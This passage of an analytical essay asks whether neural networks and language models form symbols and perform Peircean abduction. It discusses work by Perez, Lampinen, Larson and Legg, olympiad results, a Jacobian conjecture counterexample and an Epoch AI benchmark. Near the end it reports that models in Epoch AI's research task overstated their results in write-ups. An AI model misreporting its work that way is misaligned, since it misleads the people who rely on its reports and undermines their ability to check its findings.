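They also studied how conventions change, which bears on the "malleable" criterion. Once a population had settled on a letter, they added agents that always played the other one. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. Among the models, the threshold ranged from 2% for Llama 3, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

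So language models can arrive at a convention that nobody chose for them, but this is a limited kind of construction. The experimenters supplied the letters and the reward for matching, while restaurant staff who need a new word have to notice the need and think of the word themselves. Agreement doesn't require much understanding either. Ashery and colleagues compared their results with a mathematical model of the naming game, in which agents that follow a few simple rules and know no language moved from disorder to consensus in the same way.

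Another limitation is that the letters in this game do not name anything. When all 24 agents say M, they share a convention about what to say, but M has no object, so it is hard to call it a symbol in Peirce's sense. The networks of 2016 had less general ability, but their signals referred to pictures. A better test of Perez's verdict would have language models invent words for things they had to find or avoid.

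### Symbol systems as tools

Lampinen returned to the subject in a 2026 essay, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, where he argues that manipulating symbols by strict rules is not an innate part of human thought. People, he says, are good at finding patterns and poor at logic, so they write equations down, which breaks a hard inference into steps that are each easy to see. With practice they can do some of this work in their heads, imperfectly. He traces this view to connectionism, the school of psychology that models the mind with neural networks, and thinks language models now do mathematics in much the same way.

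Lampinen's main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 DeepMind's system worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a language model guided a search through possible steps, much as in AlphaGo. The system reached silver-medal level. In 2025 a system that reasoned in ordinary language throughout reached gold. He concludes that removing the requirement for strictly checkable steps improved the results. He adds that general-purpose language models have since settled open research problems, including the Jacobian conjecture.

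The comparison is weaker evidence about causes than he suggests. The two systems were a year apart, and the underlying language models had improved, so we can't tell how much of the change in medal came from giving up Lean. The comparison does show that a network can do mathematics at this level without a built-in formal system. This refutes the old view that networks are suited to perception and must leave reasoning to something else. Perez's 2017 essay made a version of the same division. If Lampinen is right, logic also relies heavily on intuition.

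The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the classic argument against this position. Anyone who understands "Anna loves Ben" also understands "Ben loves Anna", and they thought this could only be because the mind builds sentences out of parts according to rules. A network that could do the same would merely be one way of implementing those rules. Lampinen replies that people are less systematic than this implies. In his first study, people who had learned some elementary group theory through worked examples scored close to chance when asked about the general rules. In other experiments, adults applied the rules of something they had just learned to new cases correctly only 70 to 90% of the time. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer that people may have the rules but slip in applying them, as they do in long division. Error rates alone aren't enough to choose between the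 two explanations, though slips can't easily explain near-chance scores.

The essay helps explain the criterion that puzzled Perez. In a footnote, Lampinen says he regards symbols as "inherently subjective and graded". Their subjectivity follows from the 2021 definition. The mathematical cases make "graded" easier to understand, since students, professional mathematicians and language models all use the same notation with different degrees of reliability, and even the professionals publish mistakes.

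It also suggests how a machine might connect the two halves of cognition that Perez wanted to join in 2020. The network can learn to use a notation that people already share, instead of having to produce symbols from its own internal states, and practice with that notation then changes the network. This is advanced receptive behaviour. But the 2025 system wrote its proofs in algebra and English, conventions that people had established long before, and the contest did not require it to invent a notation that other mathematicians would want to adopt.

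## Abduction and what general intelligence would require

Peirce used the word "abduction" to mean thinking of an explanation for an unexpected fact. Scientists, and people in ordinary life, have to do this more often than they have to prove a given statement, as olympiad contestants do. Explicit statements by Perez on abduction are hard to find. He has written a great deal about intuition and signs, but readers mostly have to infer from what he says about reasoning whether he thinks networks abduce.

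Intuition is easy to confuse with abduction. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an article about the computer scientist Erik Larson, describes abduction as the ability to come up with intuitions and hypotheses and to guess better than chance. If Perez is right that deep learning is artificial intuition, then by this description neural networks have been performing abduction for years, though Larson thinks they don't perform it at all.

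Peirce gives the connection some support, because he regarded perception as an extreme case of abduction. Someone who sees a dim shape as a dog has in effect guessed what would explain the shape, and a network that labels a photograph "dog" does something similar. But Peirce also thought that reasoning has to be open to criticism and control. Someone who guesses which bag the beans came from can reconsider, while people can't help seeing the dog. Perez's artificial intuition is closer to perception than to reasoning in this sense.

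Perez's 2017 essay in KDnuggets comes closest to discussing abduction in a passage on consciousness, where he observes that three theories he associates with consciousness all include a mechanism for tracking causes and effects. Abduction often means inferring a cause from its effect, but a system could learn which events follow which without ever proposing a cause it had not observed.

According to BRIK64's *What Artificial Intuition Gets Right* (2026), Perez's later Quaternion Process Theory combines the distinction between fast and slow thinking with one between fluency and empathy, giving four modes: pattern recognition, mathematical reasoning, social reading and moral deliberation. None of these is abduction, the forming of hypotheses, and the account doesn't connect the theory to Peirce. The account is also second-hand and comes from a company promoting its own software.

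### Larson's argument that nobody can program abduction

Larson made his case in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and The Next Web (2021) reprinted the article about it that September. He sorts AI by Peirce's kinds of inference. Classical programs deduce conclusions from rules and facts that engineers supply, while machine learning induces patterns from examples. He told TechTalks that the three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so no combination of deduction and induction will produce abduction. A review from the Independent Institute summarizes the book as arguing that human-level intelligence requires abduction, that no one knows how to program abduction, and that computers therefore don't have human-level intelligence.

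TechTalks illustrates abduction with a wet street. Rain is the obvious explanation, but the sun is out and the pavement is dry. Then you notice a road-washing tanker parked nearby and conclude that it wet the road. A program could handle part of this with Bayes's theorem, which makes the probability of a hypothesis, given the evidence, proportional to

P(hypothesis) × P(evidence given the hypothesis)

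Suppose you think, before looking outside, that there is a 0.2 probability that it rained and a 0.02 probability that a tanker passed. The probability of a wet road beside a dry pavement is 0.01 if it rained and 0.8 if the tanker passed.

Rain: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002

Tanker: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016

The tanker is now eight times as probable as rain. But if the real cause is a burst pipe, the calculation can't find it, because nobody included burst pipes among the possible causes. This is roughly why Larson calls Bayesian networks, which calculate with probabilities this way, "abduction in name only". He also dismisses the abductive logic programming of the 1980s and 1990s as a form of deduction.

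The dispute is partly about what "abduction" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an older sense, explanatory reasoning that generates hypotheses, from the usual modern sense, explanatory reasoning that justifies them. The calculation about the tanker is abduction only in the modern sense, and Larson also wants abduction in the older sense.

*Probabilistic Abduction* accepts that training is induction but argues that a trained network abduces whenever it classifies something. In its example, the features of a photograph are the facts to explain, and the network infers backwards to a label, such as "cat", that would explain them. This is a useful correction to Larson because it separates how a network learned from what it does afterwards. The example is less convincing because the trained function takes the features and returns a label, which in Peirce's terms looks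 like a deduction that applies a rule to a case. It resembles abduction only if we treat the cat as the cause of the features, and even then the network can only pick from a fixed list of labels.

Larson's point that abduction is formally distinct doesn't show that machines can't perform it. A deduction can't produce a new hypothesis, but a machine built from rule-following parts still might, just as people make guesses although no single brain cell does. The premise that no one knows how to program abduction doesn't rule it out either, since nobody knew how to write rules for recognising faces, yet networks learned to do it from examples. Perez took a similar view in 2017, when he wrote that AGI might be only an accidental discovery away.

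Larson answers that with machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data", whereas people often reach conclusions that no record of the past contains. This is a claim about what trained systems can produce, so their results can be evidence against it.

### Unpredictability and new ideas

In December 2024 Perez argued that reasoning is unpredictable because it makes new conceptual links. The argument has some merit, since anyone who could predict exactly what new idea a colleague will have would already have that idea. But a geometry teacher can often predict which connection a pupil is about to make, even though the connection is new to the pupil.

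The reverse inference is worse, and it is tempting when a model writes something surprising. A language model usually picks its next token at random, after converting the tokens' scores, z, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The user or developer sets T, the "temperature". If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 when T is 1. Raising T to 2 changes them to 0.73 and 0.27. This makes the output harder to predict, although the scores are the same and the network has not connected one thing with another. Deduction can be unpredictable too, since people often run long calculations because they can't tell how they will come out. Unpredictability is therefore not enough for an abduction, which has to explain a surprising fact.

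That same month, subscribers to Peirce-L, an email list about Peirce, discussed whether language models abduce. Peter Coy had suggested in the *New York Times* that models such as OpenAI's o1 might. Mike Bergman disagreed, though he admitted that he was judging only from his own use of them. He found that they helped him work on a hypothesis he supplied but didn't come up with new ones.

Frederik Stjernfelt had no doubt that deep learning abduces. When his wife is late, he guesses that she was held up at work, met a friend, or saw something in a shop window. Most abductions are as ordinary as these and many are wrong, so he thought it natural that language models make so many false statements. His complaint was that they couldn't identify which of their claims were guesses or test them. He is probably too generous in treating the false statements as abductions. When a model gives the wrong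 birthday for a minor poet, the birthday doesn't explain anything. His point about testing is more useful, because it identifies a part of inquiry that a model might lack even if it is good at guessing.

### Signs that interpret one another

Perez also wrote in December 2024 about "semantic closure", in which signs interpret one another. Word vectors are a good example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", though nobody who wrote the training text intended it. This fits the part of Peirce's theory in which interpretants are further signs. But Peirce also required a sign to be constrained by an object, and signs can interpret one another consistently even when what they describe doesn't exist, as in a novel about an imaginary country.

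Legg, a philosopher at Deakin University, argues in *Peirce and Generative AI* that language models are roughly in that position. She thinks engineers have captured symbols extremely well but left out indices and icons. She imagines finding a bright pink beetle of an unknown species and naming it. The name begins as an index because it connects her with the beetle in front of her. Descriptions such as "bright pink" are icons, drawn from what she sees. As other people find more of the beetles, at different ages and in different places, they correct and generalise the descriptions, and the name grows into a symbol. A language model receives what biologists write about the beetles but never observes one.

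Legg thinks this explains why ChatGPT confidently gave false answers. OpenAI said in 2022 that there was no source of truth during the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good responses. She also mentions model collapse, the damage that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in models trained indiscriminately on other models' output.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs, and one rare word makes up a thousandth of the text. The next model learns from 1,000 words that the first one generates. The chance that the rare word is missing is

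0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

When each model in a series is trained on the previous model's output, later models cannot produce anything that is missing from that output unless somebody adds fresh text. A closed system of signs can therefore lose things that contact with the outside would have preserved. This applies to indiscriminate training on generated text, but a developer who keeps only the generated programs that run is letting something other than text determine what the next model learns.

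The argument about icons is harder to accept. For Peirce, an icon can resemble its object in structure, as a map does, and Legg's main example of structure is logical form. She reports an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies. She also cites a test of propositional logic on which ChatGPT scored 48% and GPT-4 scored 64%. But these systems are old, and a model that wrote gold-medal proofs in 2025 had to keep long arguments consistent, which suggests it had some grasp of logical form. Legg could reply that she asks for absolute rejection of contradictions, not consistency nearly all the time. But people contradict themselves too, and we still count them as inquirers.

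Her point about indices has lasted better. But it doesn't apply equally to every system, because a language model can be connected to things other than text.

### Rival explanations of a bug

In March 2025 Perez wrote that "you pretty much have AGI" when Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 can explore rival explanations of a bug. He does not name Peirce there, but debugging closely fits Peirce's account of inquiry.

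Suppose an online shop's nightly sales report keeps leaving out a few orders. One explanation is that the server's clock is in the wrong time zone, so late orders count towards the next day. Another is that the program gives up when a database search takes too long. If the clock is wrong, the missing orders will all come from the late evening and appear in the next report. If the search is timing out, orders will go missing mainly on busy days and won't appear at all. Thinking of these explanations is abduction, working out what each predicts is deduction, and checking the predictions against the records is induction, which is the order Peirce gave them.

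A model that can run the program also gets the indices that Legg says language models lack. The gap in the report is a real effect of the fault, as smoke is of a fire, and the model can change the code and see whether the gap goes away. This also answers Stjernfelt's complaint, at least for this kind of work. Legg's conclusion allows for something like this, since she limits it to language models as currently implemented.

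Still, abduction is easier in debugging than it often is elsewhere. Programmers have been writing about time-zone errors for decades, so a model can usually pick an explanation from known faults, much as the man in Peirce's example picks from the bags in the room. It can also test the explanation in seconds. The kinetic theory of gases couldn't be picked from a set of known explanations, and it took a long time to find out whether the particles it proposed existed. If general intelligence includes forming and testing theories like that, exploring rival explanations of a bug is good evidence of progress towards general intelligence but doesn't show that it has been achieved.

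### Proposing, choosing and testing in 2026

By 2026 there was evidence from much harder problems. It helps to assess separately how well a system can propose a hypothesis, choose one worth pursuing, and test it, because a system may be good at one and poor at another.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials. For example, the map

F(x, y) = (x, y + x²)

leaves x alone and adds x² to y. The determinant of its partial derivatives is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1 at every point, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u, v − u²), undoes it. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial map will undo the original. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable had helped to find a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

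The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Checking it takes only algebra. One calculates the determinant and then shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so that nothing could undo it. Finding it is another matter. A polynomial in three variables of degree up to five has 56 coefficients, and a map in three dimensions needs three such polynomials, which makes 168. Even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are

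3¹⁶⁸ ≈ 10⁸⁰

maps to try.

This counts against Larson's claim that the inferences have to be in the data, since no training text could have contained a counterexample that nobody knew. It also suggests that the model was good at choosing where to look. Peirce thought that people guess right too often for it to be luck, and credited a natural affinity between the mind and the world. Gary Fuhrman, another contributor to the Peirce-L discussion, said that AI generates hypotheses without this "light of nature" because it is inorganic, but the model still found the counterexample.

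Larson could fairly say that the counterexample isn't an abduction in Peirce's sense, because it refutes a conjecture but doesn't explain a surprising fact, and the test was a deduction. People had also posed the question long before.

Epoch AI, a research group, set models a task closer to ordinary science in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The test was demanding, because most ideas that human researchers try also fail and the models had to match one that worked, but they still achieved little with a large budget.

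It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether the models lacked good ideas or pursued the wrong ones. Two newer models had prior knowledge of the human method, so they didn't have to come up with it themselves. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. The models without that knowledge also overstated their results in their write-ups. For Peirce this would be a serious failure, because abduction only proposes a hypothesis, which must then be tested by induction. An investigator who exaggerates the test results may never look for a better hypothesis.

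BRIK64 reports Perez's concern that AI now produces work faster than people can review it, and his proposal that a model's intuition should guide the search while formal proof checks what it finds. BRIK64 objects that when a model writes both a program and its tests, passing the tests shows only that the model's work is consistent with itself. The objection doesn't apply to the Jacobian counterexample, because anyone can calculate the determinant. It matters more for experimental work like Epoch AI's task, where no proof can establish that a training method is any good and somebody has to judge which experiments to run and what they show. Perez's test of March 2025 was too easy, because the models that did poorly on Epoch AI's task were well over a year newer than Claude 3.7 and could certainly explore rival explanations of a bug.
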